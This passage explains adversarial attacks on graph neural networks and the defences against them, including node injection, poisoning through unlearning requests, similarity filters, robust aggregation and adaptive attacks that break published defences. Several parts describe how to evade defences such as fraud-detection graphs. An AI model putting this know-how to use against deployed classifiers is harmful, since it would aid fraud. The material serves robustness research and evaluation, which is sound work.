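| Random flips | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
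| Pairs with the highest degrees | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| STACK | 5.3% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| White-box attack | 11.4% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 5.6% |

STACK does at least twice as much harm as random flips on all four graphs. However, the centrality baselines are weak because they all pick the most central pairs, and Xu and colleagues did not test Structack's low-centrality pairs. STACK's advantage is also small in graph classification, where changing 20% of the edges lowered macro-F1 by 29.5% on average over two datasets and two models, compared with 26.0% for random flips.

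In *Black-box Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Di and colleagues propose PEEGA, an attack that uses features and links but needs no labels or queries. The attacker chooses changes that move each node's representation away from its original value and from its neighbours' original values. The second aim relies on homophily.

### Adding nodes instead of editing them

An attacker can add a node by signing up for a new account, without controlling any existing one. Filling in the profile sets the node's features, and following other accounts adds edges. The attack is harder where users must approve friend requests or where a bank checks each customer's identity.

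Injected nodes can also have features that no real node has. In the toy model from the first section, a target with three A-neighbours needs five links to B-nodes to flip, because each B-node has the feature −1. A single injected node with the feature −5 also flips it, since the average becomes (4 − 5)/5 = −0.2. A range check would catch that value, but it would miss an implausible combination of values across hundreds of features if each value is within range.

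An injection attack's success can depend heavily on unrealistic node features. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) reproduced NIPA, an earlier injection attack, and restricted the injected nodes' word features on Citeseer to zeros and ones. NIPA then raised a GCN's misclassification rate only from 22.0% to 23.0%. They attribute its stronger published results to fractional feature values.

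TDGIA, a 2021 attack on overall accuracy, links new nodes to existing ones that are easy to influence, mainly those with few links, and then adjusts the new nodes' features by following the gradients of a surrogate model. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Attack by Unlearning*, used TDGIA to poison training graphs, adding 5% more nodes with five links each. A GCN's accuracy fell from 85% to 75% on Cora, but only from 83% to 82% on Pubmed.

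### One new node against an unknown model

Tao and colleagues' own attack, G-NIA, adds one node with one link after the victim has been trained. The attacker trains a generator, a neural network that designs the new node:

1. The generator receives a surrogate's representation of the target, together with information about the target's true class and the most likely wrong class. It produces the new node's features, within the limits of existing ones.
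2. A second part of the generator uses these features to score the target and its direct neighbours, and links the new node to the one with the highest score.
3. During training, the attacker runs the surrogate on the changed graph and adjusts the generator to reduce the target's margin.

Once trained, the generator can attack new targets in about 2.5 milliseconds each. Optimising a new node separately for every target takes 1.17 seconds.

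Tao and colleagues trained the generator on a GCN and tested it on GAT and APPNP, two models that the attacker knew nothing about. APPNP spreads its predictions over many steps. The table shows the share of all test nodes that each model misclassified, including those it got wrong before the attack. AFGSM is an older injection attack based on an approximate formula for GCNs.

| Victim | Attack | Reddit | ogbn-products | Citeseer |
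|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | None | 8.45% | 24.34% | 21.09% |
| GAT | AFGSM | 45.83% | 74.85% | 38.63% |
| GAT | G-NIA | 94.60% | 95.00% | 36.49% |
| APPNP | None | 6.65% | 18.58% | 19.91% |
| APPNP | AFGSM | 33.38% | 67.65% | 30.09% |
| APPNP | G-NIA | 99.85% | 99.14% | 28.91% |

The features probably explain much of the difference between datasets. Features are continuous on Reddit, where nodes are posts, and on ogbn-products, where nodes are Amazon products, so the attacker can set each feature anywhere between the lowest and highest existing values. On Citeseer, the attacker can only choose which words the new paper contains, and it can't contain more words than an average paper. Knowing the type of model also matters more on Citeseer. When the surrogate was also a GAT, G-NIA's rate against GAT there was 73.7%, about twice the rate in the table.

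The Reddit result may overstate the danger to the full network. Tao and colleagues used a random sample of its posts, which removed every link to posts outside the sample. The remaining posts had 3.7 links on average, and nodes with few links are easier to flip.

### Attacking through deletion requests

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people demand that a company erase their data. Retraining a model after every request takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained weights to resemble those of a model trained without the data. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this adjustment by adding nodes before training, waiting until the model is in use, and then asking the company to delete those nodes.

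The attacker knows the graph but not the model or the unlearning method. They train a surrogate and simulate unlearning with a single step:

$$\theta_{\text{un}} = \theta_{\text{inj}} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\sum_{v \in \text{kept}} \ell_v - \gamma \sum_{v \in \text{deleted}} \ell_v\Big).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{inj}}$ are the weights after training with the injected nodes, $\ell_v$ is the loss on labelled node v, η is the step size, and γ sets the strength of forgetting. The step lowers the loss on the nodes that stay and raises it on those that leave. The attacker designs the injected nodes' features and links so that the same step also ruins predictions for the unlabelled nodes. A second term in the attack loss limits the damage when other users delete their accounts, so that their deletions don't trigger the collapse too early.

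Zhang and colleagues added 5% more nodes, with five links each, and trained a GCN on the enlarged graph. The table shows the GCN's accuracy in per cent before and after deletion, averaged over five runs. GIF and CEU estimate how much the deleted data influenced the weights, and gradient ascent raises the loss on that data directly.

| Unlearning method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
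| GIF | 81.6 → 61.0 | 73.8 → 20.7 | 83.5 → 24.4 | 43.2 → 28.6 |
| CEU | 79.0 → 58.0 | 72.7 → 22.8 | 81.0 → 21.5 | 43.2 → 28.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 82.6 → 47.9 | 73.5 → 41.4 | 82.8 → 68.0 | 43.2 → 30.1 |

An attacker can do some of this damage without carefully designing the injected nodes. When the nodes were random, deleting them by gradient ascent still lowered accuracy on Cora from 83.0% to 51.7%, and deleting them with CEU lowered it on Pubmed from 79.5% to 38.5%. With GIF on Citeseer, however, only the designed nodes did harm, and they lowered accuracy by 53 points.

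The attacker needs many accounts, since 5% of the nodes is about 135 on Cora and would be 50,000 on a platform with a million users. The attack also depends on the company using approximate unlearning, because full retraining without the deleted nodes would remove their influence. A company could test the adjusted weights on labelled nodes before using them, and retrain if accuracy has collapsed.

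## What each defence does and what it assumes about the attack

A defender can clean the graph, change how the model combines a node's neighbours, or change how the model trains. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into these three groups. They noticed that some designers study the edges that one attack adds, often Nettack, find a property that separates those edges from genuine ones, and build a filter around it. The filter works only against attacks that add edges with that property, so a tester who knows the property can predict which attacks will evade the filter.

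### Deleting links between dissimilar nodes

Wu and colleagues found that attacks on Cora-ML tended to add edges rather than delete them, and to connect the target to papers with different words. In one case, Nettack cut a target's link to a paper with a similarity of 0.11 and added links to two papers that had no words in common with the target. Their defence, Jaccard-GCN, deletes such edges before training. For two nodes with binary features, it computes the Jaccard similarity

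$$J = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{11} + M_{10} + M_{01}},$$

where $M_{11}$ counts the features that both nodes have, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ count those that only the first or only the second has.

Take a vocabulary of eight words and two linked papers:

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper u | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

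Papers u and v share one word, u has three that v lacks, and v has two that u lacks, so their Jaccard similarity J is 1/6, or 0.17. With a threshold of 0.2, the defence deletes the edge between them. If the attacker can add one of the three missing words to v, J rises to 2/6, or 0.33, and the edge stays.

A threshold of 0.2 would be too strict for real papers, since the genuine link that Nettack cut had a similarity of only 0.11. Wu and colleagues deleted only edges with a similarity of exactly zero, and Jin, Ma and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.1 in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020). With the threshold at zero, accuracy on the clean Cora-ML graph fell only from 80.9% to 80.7%, and training took only 7.5 seconds longer.

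Jaccard-GCN should stop Nettack, FGA and any other attack that joins nodes with nothing in common. It should miss false edges between nodes that share a few words but belong to different classes, and injected nodes whose features the attacker copied from the target. It can't restore edges that the attacker deleted. On Polblogs, which has no node features, researchers usually give each node a single feature that no other node has. Every similarity is then zero, so the filter would delete every edge.

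### Keeping only the strongest patterns of links

SVD-GCN ignores the features and looks for false edges in the adjacency matrix itself. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, and the defence keeps the r strongest:

$$A \approx A_r = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix A come from hubs and large communities, while a few stray edges mostly affect the weak ones. The defence's designers had observed this for Nettack's edges. A GCN then trains on $A_r$, the rank-r approximation of A, instead of A itself. The rank r is a tuning choice, and Jin and colleagues tried values from 5 to 200.

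SVD-GCN probably does well against direct attacks because false edges at one node form a weak pattern. Five such edges form a pattern of strength (singular value) √5, or about 2.2, whereas a hub with 100 neighbours forms one of strength 10. *GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) suggests instead that many false edges at one node create "high-rank noise", but that can't be quite right, because edges that all meet at one node raise the rank of the adjacency matrix by at most two.

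This also suggests how to get past the defence. In the earlier example of two separate stars with four leaves each, four patterns reproduce the graph exactly. The low-rank approximation preserves all of a new edge between the two hubs but only a quarter of one between two leaves, by an estimate that Mujkanovic and colleagues use. Against an undefended GCN, the edge between leaves had twice the weight of the edge between hubs, so the defence reverses which edge the attacker should prefer. SVD-GCN should therefore stop attacks that favour nodes with few links, such as Nettack and probably Structack, but miss attacks that link to hubs. Mujkanovic and colleagues did find links to high-degree nodes particularly effective against it. The simple baseline L¹D-RND adds such links.

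### Learning a cleaner graph during training

A filter that runs once before training deletes edges without measuring whether they are useful for classification. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* gives this as a reason to learn the graph and the model together. Wu and colleagues had already tried a simple version of this on one Cora-ML node. After Nettack's changes, a GCN misclassified the node with a confidence of 0.998. When they let training adjust the edge weights too, the GCN gave the right class with a confidence of 0.912, and most edges between dissimilar nodes ended up with low weights.

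ProGNN, by Jin and colleagues, adds explicit rules about what a clean graph should look like. It replaces A with a learned matrix S, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and minimises

$$\|A-S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2 + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{train}}(f_\theta(S,X),y).$$

The first term keeps S close to the graph the defender received. The second adds up the entries of S, which favours few edges. The third, the nuclear norm, adds up the singular values and favours a low rank. The fourth penalises links between nodes with different features $x_i$ and $x_j$, where $d_i$ is node i's degree in S. The last is the GCN's own training loss. Training alternates between the graph and the model:

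1. Move S a small step in the direction that lowers the differentiable terms.
2. Subtract a fixed amount from every singular value of S, setting negative results to zero. With a subtraction of 1, for example, the values 5, 2 and 0.5 become 4, 1 and 0.
3. Shrink every entry of S in the same way, then make S symmetric and move any entry outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Train the GCN on S for a few steps, and repeat.

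Jin and colleagues based the rules on Metattack. They saw that it quickly raised the rank of the adjacency matrix and tended to add edges between nodes with very different features. When they tested the terms separately on Cora and Citeseer, the low-rank term helped most. Learning S first and training the GCN afterwards worked under heavy attacks but failed under lighter ones, so joint training matters.

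ProGNN should stop poisoning attacks that add edges between communities. Its problem statement assumes that the attacker changed only the edges, not the features, and false features would also mislead the fourth term. False edges between similar nodes in the same community break none of the rules. ProGNN also does not cover evasion attacks, because it cleans the graph during training. If the defender later runs the trained GCN on a new graph, the edges of that graph have not been cleaned.

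### Weighting neighbours by similarity: GNNGuard

GNNGuard moves the similarity check inside the model and repeats it at every layer. For node u and neighbour v with representations $h_u$ and $h_v$, it computes the cosine similarity and turns it into a weight:

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}, \qquad \alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}}\cdot\frac{n_u}{n_u+1}.$$

The sum runs over u's neighbours, $n_u$ is the number of them with non-zero similarity, and u itself gets the remaining weight of $1/(n_u+1)$. If three neighbours have similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, their weights are 0.47, 0.24 and 0.04, and the node's own is 0.25. GNNGuard can also prune the third edge entirely. To prevent the graph from changing abruptly between layers, it blends the pruned weights $\hat\alpha$ with those of the previous layer:

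$$\omega_{uv}^{(k)} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{(k-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^{(k)}.$$

As described in its paper, GNNGuard uses a small learned function to choose which edges to prune. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the published code turns this function off and instead drops every edge with a similarity below 0.1. Two studies of GNNGuard may therefore have tested different defences.

GNNGuard works with continuous features and with most GNN types, unlike Jaccard-GCN, which relies on word overlap. In Zhang and Zitnik's example, Nettack added four false links between a paper on internet technology and papers on artificial intelligence. The retrained model misclassified the paper as artificial intelligence, but with GNNGuard it classified the paper correctly. GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN should still stop the same attacks, and both should miss false edges between similar nodes.

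### Weighting neighbours by uncertainty: RGCN

RGCN represents each node by a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance for every dimension, instead of a single list of numbers. A neighbour with high variance counts for less. If $m_j$ and $v_j$ are node j's mean and variance after the layer's weights, the new mean of node i is

$$m_i' = \sum_j \frac{m_j \odot e^{-\gamma v_j}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}},$$

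where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the sum includes i itself. With γ = 1, a dimension with variance 0 keeps its full weight, and one with variance 2 keeps 14%. The last layer draws a random sample from each node's distribution and classifies that.

The variances are meant to absorb the effect of an attack. This is plausible when the changes are spread over many nodes, but less so when they all touch the target. Zhang and Zitnik tentatively explain RGCN's failure against direct Nettack attacks this way. The formula also has no term that compares a neighbour with the node it influences. A typical, clearly classified paper on another topic may have low variance, so a false link to it may pass at nearly full weight. Successful attacks often choose such nodes, according to the 2025 study of structural noise discussed earlier.

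### Replacing the average with a median

The Soft Median, by Geisler and colleagues, borrows from robust statistics, where the median resists extreme values better than the mean. It first finds the median of the neighbours' representations in each dimension. If $c_j$ is neighbour j's distance from that median, D the number of dimensions and T a temperature, the neighbour's weight is

$$s_j = \frac{e^{-c_j/(T\sqrt{D})}}{\sum_k e^{-c_k/(T\sqrt{D})}}.$$

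A very high temperature gives the ordinary mean, while a temperature near zero selects the neighbour closest to the median. In a GCN, these weights multiply the usual edge weights.

For any finite T, the Soft Median has a breakdown point of 0.5, so an attacker must control about half of the inputs to move the result arbitrarily far. Geisler and colleagues note that this doesn't prove robustness to attacks, and the toy model from the first section shows why. The target and its three A-neighbours have the value +1, and the false neighbours have −1. With T = 1 and three false edges, the plain average is 0.14 and the Soft Median is 0.82. But both turn negative at the fifth false edge, when the false neighbours become the majority, so the attacker needs the same number of edges against either one.

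The Soft Median does much better against the single injected node with the feature −5, which flipped the plain average. It gives that node almost no weight, and the result stays at 0.996. It should stop attacks that use a few extreme nodes but miss those that outnumber the genuine neighbours with ordinary-looking ones. Nodes with one or two links are easy to attack in the second way. The standard version partly compensates by first connecting each node to up to 64 others that a random walk from it often reaches.

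### Ignoring neighbours beyond a cut-off: RUNG

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, explain why the Soft Median and two related defences, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, all weaken as the budget grows. Their argument treats a GNN layer as a step towards minimising

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\rho\left(\left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|\right) + \lambda\sum_i\|f_i - f_i^{(0)}\|^2.$$

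Here E is the set of edges, $f_i$ is node i's representation, and $f_i^{(0)}$ is what an ordinary network computes from the node's own features. The penalty ρ determines how strongly a neighbour at distance y pulls on a node. A GCN corresponds to a squared penalty, so the pull grows with distance. The Soft Median and related methods roughly correspond to ρ(y) = y, for which the pull is constant, so every false edge adds the same small error and the errors accumulate.

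Their own defence, RUNG, uses a penalty that stops growing at a cut-off γ:

$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & y < \gamma \\[4pt] \gamma/2 & y \ge \gamma \end{cases} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad W_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{y_{ij}}-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right).$$

$W_{ij}$ is the resulting edge weight, and RUNG recomputes it in each of its ten layers. The table shows the pull (edge weight times distance) for γ = 2. Only comparisons within a column matter.

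| Distance y | Squared penalty (GCN) | ρ(y) = y | RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the toy model, ignoring degree scaling, A-nodes and B-nodes are a distance of 2 apart. With γ = 2, a B-neighbour has no influence on the target, so no number of such edges can flip it. RUNG should therefore stop attacks with large budgets as well as small ones, provided that the false neighbours are far from the target. Hou and colleagues found that RUNG pushed attackers towards edges between nodes with small differences, which it will probably fail to stop.

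RUNG's protection depends on the target node's own features, because it compares each neighbour with the node itself, whereas the Soft Median compares each neighbour with the rest of the neighbourhood. If a fraudster copies an honest profile, the account's features differ from those of the other fraudsters it links to, and RUNG may discard the links that would have exposed it.

### Training for consistency: GRAND

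GRAND leaves the graph as it is and tries to make the model depend less on any single node. During training, it sets the features of randomly chosen nodes to zero and averages what remains over neighbourhoods of increasing size:

$$\bar X = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\hat A^k \hat X.$$

$\hat X$ is the feature matrix after the random deletions, and $\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix with self-edges and the GCN's scaling. GRAND creates several such copies, classifies each with an ordinary network, and adds a loss that penalises differences between each copy's prediction and a sharpened version of their average. At a temperature of 0.5, for instance, sharpening changes average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31.

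If GRAND's prediction for a node stays the same when random neighbours are removed, one or two false neighbours should also do less harm. However, GRAND has no step that identifies false edges, and at test time it uses every node's features. It should help most against small or scattered changes. It should miss a group of false neighbours that all favour the same wrong class, since removing some at random leaves the others. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found edge deletions disproportionately effective against GRAND, GNNGuard and the Soft Median. The last two can lower an edge's weight but can't restore a deleted one.

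### Adversarial training as a contest between two players

Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it learns. It solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{A'\in\Phi(A)}\ \sum_{v\in V_L}\ell\big(f_\theta(A',X)_v,\,y_v\big).$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model within the budget Φ(A), and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the harm. Neither can be solved exactly in practice. In each round, the defender runs a new attack, such as PGD, and takes a training step on the changed graph.

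Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up for image classifiers, but Gosch and colleagues found that earlier versions for graphs had been tested in a misleading way. The best-known version, from the 2019 study that introduced PGD for graphs, combined adversarial training with self-training, in which the defender trains a model on the clean graph, uses its predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled nodes, and then trains a second model on all nodes. The unlabelled nodes included the test nodes, so the second model was trained on the first model's clean-graph predictions for the same nodes it was later tested on.

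Gosch and colleagues tested the separate effects of self-training and adversarial training by attacking GCNs on Cora with PGD and a budget of 10% of the edges. Self-training alone produced most of the gain. Adding adversarial training improved the result only slightly, and adversarial training alone could reduce robustness. They then trained a more flexible model, GPRGNN, against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contained. Its accuracy hardly fell under severe attacks, because it had learned to ignore the edges and had memorised which features went with which pseudo-label.

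To rule out such memorisation, Gosch and colleagues tested inductively. They also enforced their per-node limits during training, using a new attack called LR-BCD, and replaced the GCN, whose averaging rule is fixed, with models that learn how far to look:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k \hat A^k H\Big).$$

H holds the scores that an ordinary network computes from each node's own features, and the learned coefficient $\gamma_k$ sets the weight of information from k steps away. If only $\gamma_0$ differs from zero, the model ignores the links. Training can therefore find a mixture that still uses the graph but is less affected by false edges. On Cora-ML, with unseen test nodes, an attack reduced the model's accuracy about a quarter as much after this training as after standard training.

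Adversarial training should stop evasion attacks that resemble the ones used in training. It does not cover larger budgets, false features or injected nodes unless the defender trains on them too. Poisoning is a deeper problem because the defender needs a clean graph to start from, and Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that starting from a poisoned one may reinforce the attack.

### Defences for one attack and defences for any

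An attack-specific defence relies on a trace that a particular attack leaves. SVD-GCN is the clearest case, since its designers built it to counter Nettack. Jin and colleagues say this is why its performance declines rapidly under Metattack, which spreads its changes over the whole graph. An attack-agnostic defence limits the effect of any change, however the attacker found it. The Soft Median's breakdown point is such a limit because it holds for every set of neighbours.

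A defence that succeeds against several attacks may still depend on something those attacks have in common. Wu and colleagues called Jaccard-GCN "attack-independent" because it restored most predictions under four different attacks, but all four tended to connect dissimilar nodes. The experiment shows that the filter doesn't depend on how the attacker searches for edges, but it doesn't test attacks that favour a different kind of edge. The same caution applies to ProGNN, which Jin and colleagues tested against Nettack, Metattack and random edges.

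Most defences are neither fully attack-specific nor fully attack-agnostic. RUNG's formula doesn't refer to any attack, but it protects only against distant neighbours. Adversarial training is meant to protect against every change within the budget, but the defender can train only on the changes that the chosen attack finds. Describing a defence by the set of changes it covers is therefore more useful than calling it "specific" or "agnostic", because a tester can compare that set with the threat model.

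### When linked nodes normally differ

Jaccard-GCN, ProGNN, GNNGuard and RUNG all treat a difference between linked nodes as a sign of a possible attack. The Soft Median gives less weight to neighbours that differ from the majority. All five therefore rely on some form of homophily, because they need linked nodes to have similar features or representations. Such nodes usually, but not always, share a class.

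A similarity filter assumes that genuine edges join similar nodes, which is wrong for a payment network where fraudsters mostly deal with honest customers. There, the filter removes genuine links between fraudsters and customers, so accuracy may fall even without an attack. It also keeps the most harmful false edges, because a fraudster in such a network hides by linking to other fraudsters, whose accounts are similar. Where links are nearly unrelated to class, as in the Chameleon and Squirrel datasets, similarity is little help in deciding which edges to trust.

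Zhang and Zitnik offer a version of GNNGuard for such graphs. It compares nodes by structural role instead of by features, using counts of the same 73 orbits as GOttack. They tested it on artificial graphs made of a cycle with small house-shaped attachments, where it protected five types of GNN better than RGCN or SVD-GCN did. But each node's label was its structural role, so the new similarity measure matched the labels by design. The result doesn't carry over to fraud, where a fraudster and a shopkeeper may occupy the same position in the network.

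Other mechanisms depend less on homophily. A low-rank approximation can preserve a graph in which fraudsters link only to customers, because its patterns are as simple as those of a graph with two closed communities. The learned coefficients in Gosch and colleagues' models can be negative, so a neighbour that appears to belong to one class can make the model less likely to assign the node to that class. Hou and colleagues tested RUNG mainly on homophilous graphs and left extending it to heterophilous ones for future work.

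The table lists what each defence assumes and which attacks violate the assumption. Heterophilous graphs also violate the assumption of the five defences that rely on homophily.

| Defence | Assumption | Attacks outside the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | False edges join nodes with almost no features in common | Edges between nodes that share a few features; copied features; deletions |
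| SVD-GCN | False edges affect only the weak patterns of the adjacency matrix | Links to hubs; edges that follow strong patterns |
| ProGNN | The attacker poisons only the links, and false edges raise the rank or join dissimilar nodes | False features; edges between similar nodes in one community; evasion on a new graph |
| GNNGuard | False neighbours have dissimilar representations at each layer | Edges between similar nodes; deletions |
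| RGCN | The variances absorb the attack's effect | Several false edges at the target; links to typical nodes of another class |
| Soft Median | Genuine neighbours are the majority and resemble each other | Enough ordinary-looking false neighbours to form a majority; deletions |
| RUNG | False neighbours are far from the node, whose own features are reliable | Edges between nodes with small differences; false features on the target |
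| GRAND | The attack depends on a few nodes | Many false neighbours that favour the same class; deletions |
| Adversarial training | The graph is clean during training, and later attacks resemble the training attack | Poisoning; larger budgets; kinds of change absent from training |

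## Testing a defence with an attack designed against it

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. For example, an attacker who knows that Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between papers with no words in common can instead link papers on different topics that share a word or two. Nettack doesn't specifically search for such pairs, so a tester who runs only Nettack will probably miss this weakness.

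Any attack gives only an upper limit on robustness. If it lowers a model's accuracy to 70%, the worst-case accuracy within the attack budget is 70% or lower, and a better attack might reach 50%. Running ten attacks instead of one helps little if all ten mostly change the same kind of edge. Researchers learned this earlier with image classifiers. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting attacks. A year later, together with Athalye, they broke seven of nine defences; those seven had seemed strong only because attackers could not get useful gradients from them. Mujkanovic and colleagues then ran a similar test on graphs.

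### Seven defences, chosen in advance

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 defences by mechanism and chose seven of them: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RGCN and the Soft Median. They usually took the most cited defence in a category, and they fixed the list before running any experiment, so they could not select the defences that happened to break. They left out adversarial training, partly because a poisoning attack on it would have to account for many smaller attacks within each training run.

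The tests used versions of Cora-ML with 2,485 nodes and Citeseer with 2,110, each with five random splits. Global attacks were limited to a number of edge changes equal to 15% of the graph's edges. Targeted attacks were run on 120 nodes per split, 20 from each of six degree ranges, and could make up to twice as many edge changes as the target had links. The attacker knew the data, the model and the defence, and was limited only by the number of edge changes allowed.

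Many of the defences did badly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for settings that improved robustness to adaptive attacks without lowering clean accuracy. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way. Without this tuning, a defence could fail because of poor settings, or look good only because the baseline was carelessly trained.

### The procedure

Their method has six steps:

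1. Understand the defence. Find out whether it filters edges, adds terms to the training loss or changes how the model combines neighbours.
2. Probe it cheaply. Try changes that worked against a similar model, or a search that needs no gradients.
3. Apply gradients. Start with a fast attack such as FGA and move on to PGD. For poisoning, differentiate through the victim's training, as Metattack does.
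4. Repair gradients that are missing or unstable, by replacing or removing the part of the defence that causes the problem.
5. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets stronger, such as the margin for one target or the tanh margin for a global attack.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as its learning rate and number of rounds.

For step 2, Mujkanovic and colleagues used a "greedy brute force" attack. It runs the defended model once for every possible edge flip at the target or its neighbours, keeps the most harmful flip and repeats the process. For a target with four neighbours on Cora-ML, choosing each flip takes about 12,400 runs. The attack is slow, but it works on any model and was usually the strongest of their targeted attacks.

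Step 4 differs most between defences. The Soft Median, for example, weights each neighbour by its distance from the median. A node that is not yet a neighbour has no such weight, so its gradient is zero and the attacker cannot tell whether linking to it would help. The researchers therefore computed distances to all nodes during the attack. For GNNGuard, they moved the filter that drops dissimilar edges to a point in the calculation where it no longer blocked the gradients. The attacker uses these altered models only to find changes to the graph, and the final score must come from the intact defence.

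Step 6 can determine the result. Metattack simulates the victim's training. When the simulation used Adam, a common optimiser, the attack did less harm than changes copied from an evasion attack, but with plain gradient descent it was among the strongest poisoning attacks.

The other strong poisoning attack was a new one, Meta-PGD, which combines Metattack's gradients with PGD's fractional edges. If P holds the fractional changes and θ(P) the weights after training on the changed graph, each round computes

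$$P \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\Big(P + \alpha\,\nabla_P\,\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta(P)}(A+P,\,X),\,y\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size and $\Pi_\Delta$ is the projection back to the budget. Like PGD, the attack can revise its earlier choices. At the end, the attacker draws 100 sets of flips and keeps the one with the highest loss. Meta-PGD sometimes stalls if it starts from the clean graph, so against some defences the researchers started it from changes that had worked on another model.

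### Breaking SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN uses a singular value decomposition to keep only the r strongest patterns of the adjacency matrix. Nettack wastes its budget on edges that this approximation removes. The gradients that gradient attacks compute through the decomposition are unreliable, because small changes to the graph can alter the patterns sharply.

Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided differentiating the decomposition. They kept the clean graph's patterns fixed and estimated how much of each change δA would survive. If $v_{k,i}$ is node i's entry in the k-th strongest eigenvector of A, then

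$$p_i = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_{k,i}^2, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{p_i + p_j}{2}, \qquad (A + \delta A)_r \approx A_r + \delta A \odot W.$$

This is the estimate used earlier for the two separate stars. With r = 4, $p$ is 1 for a hub and 0.25 for a leaf, so an edge from one hub to a leaf of the other star has W = 0.63, between the values for two hubs and two leaves. The estimate is crude on such a small graph because a new edge changes the patterns. It predicts that 25% of the edge between leaves survives, while an exact calculation gives 54%. But all of the edge between hubs survives, so the estimate ranks the two edges correctly.

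On the real graphs, the strongest eigenvectors usually had a few large entries, so the surviving changes fell mostly on a few well-connected nodes. The weights W give usable gradients for every pair of nodes and also improve other attacks. Nettack can add log W to its score, and the brute-force search can skip pairs with a weight below 0.2.

Global attacks on Cora-ML, limited to 2.5% of the edges for poisoning and 5% for evasion, reduced the accuracy of the SVD-GCN defence to 24% in one setting and 9% in the other. Random guessing among the seven classes would give 14%.

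SVD-GCN's designers had tried their own adaptive attack, which replaced the strongest patterns in Nettack's changes with those of the clean graph. This produced a dense matrix of fractional edges that far exceeded the usual budget, yet it did much less damage than the later attack. So even when a paper reports an adaptive attack, that attack may not have exploited the defence's main weakness.

The first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN. The attack on ProGNN needed more fixes. PGD's changes to the graph worked only if the victim trained from the same random starting point as the model used in the attack, so the researchers trained several copies from different starting points and picked one at random for each PGD step. They also dropped the nuclear norm while computing the attack, restarted the search several times and started Meta-PGD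 from changes found on a GCN. The attack succeeded only when they combined all of these fixes.

### Combining attacks into one score

No single attack is strongest at every budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore take the model's lowest accuracy under any attack at each budget, and call the resulting curve an envelope. An attacker with a large budget can also make fewer changes, so the envelope never rises as the budget grows. The table gives made-up accuracies, in per cent, for two attacks.

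| Budget (share of edges) | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 2% | 78 | 80 | 78 |
| 4% | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| 6% | 71 | 73 | 70 |
| 8% | 66 | 60 | 60 |

At 6%, the better attack reaches 71%, but the attacker could reuse the changes that reached 70% with the smaller budget.

To compare defences with one number, Mujkanovic and colleagues measure the area under the envelope. For global attacks, the result depends on where the measurement stops, since accuracy keeps falling at budgets that no real attacker would have. They stop at the accuracy of an MLP, an ordinary network that ignores the edges. Once a GNN does worse than that, the defender would be better off without the graph. The relative area under the curve is

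$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db,$$

where c(b) is the envelope, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ the accuracy of the MLP and $b_0$ the budget at which the two meet. They rescale the result so that an MLP scores 0% and a perfect classifier 100%. If the MLP's accuracy in the example is 60%, the area before rescaling is 100. A model that stays at 62% whatever the attacker does would seem perfectly robust if one looked only at the fall in accuracy, but over the same budgets its area is just 16.

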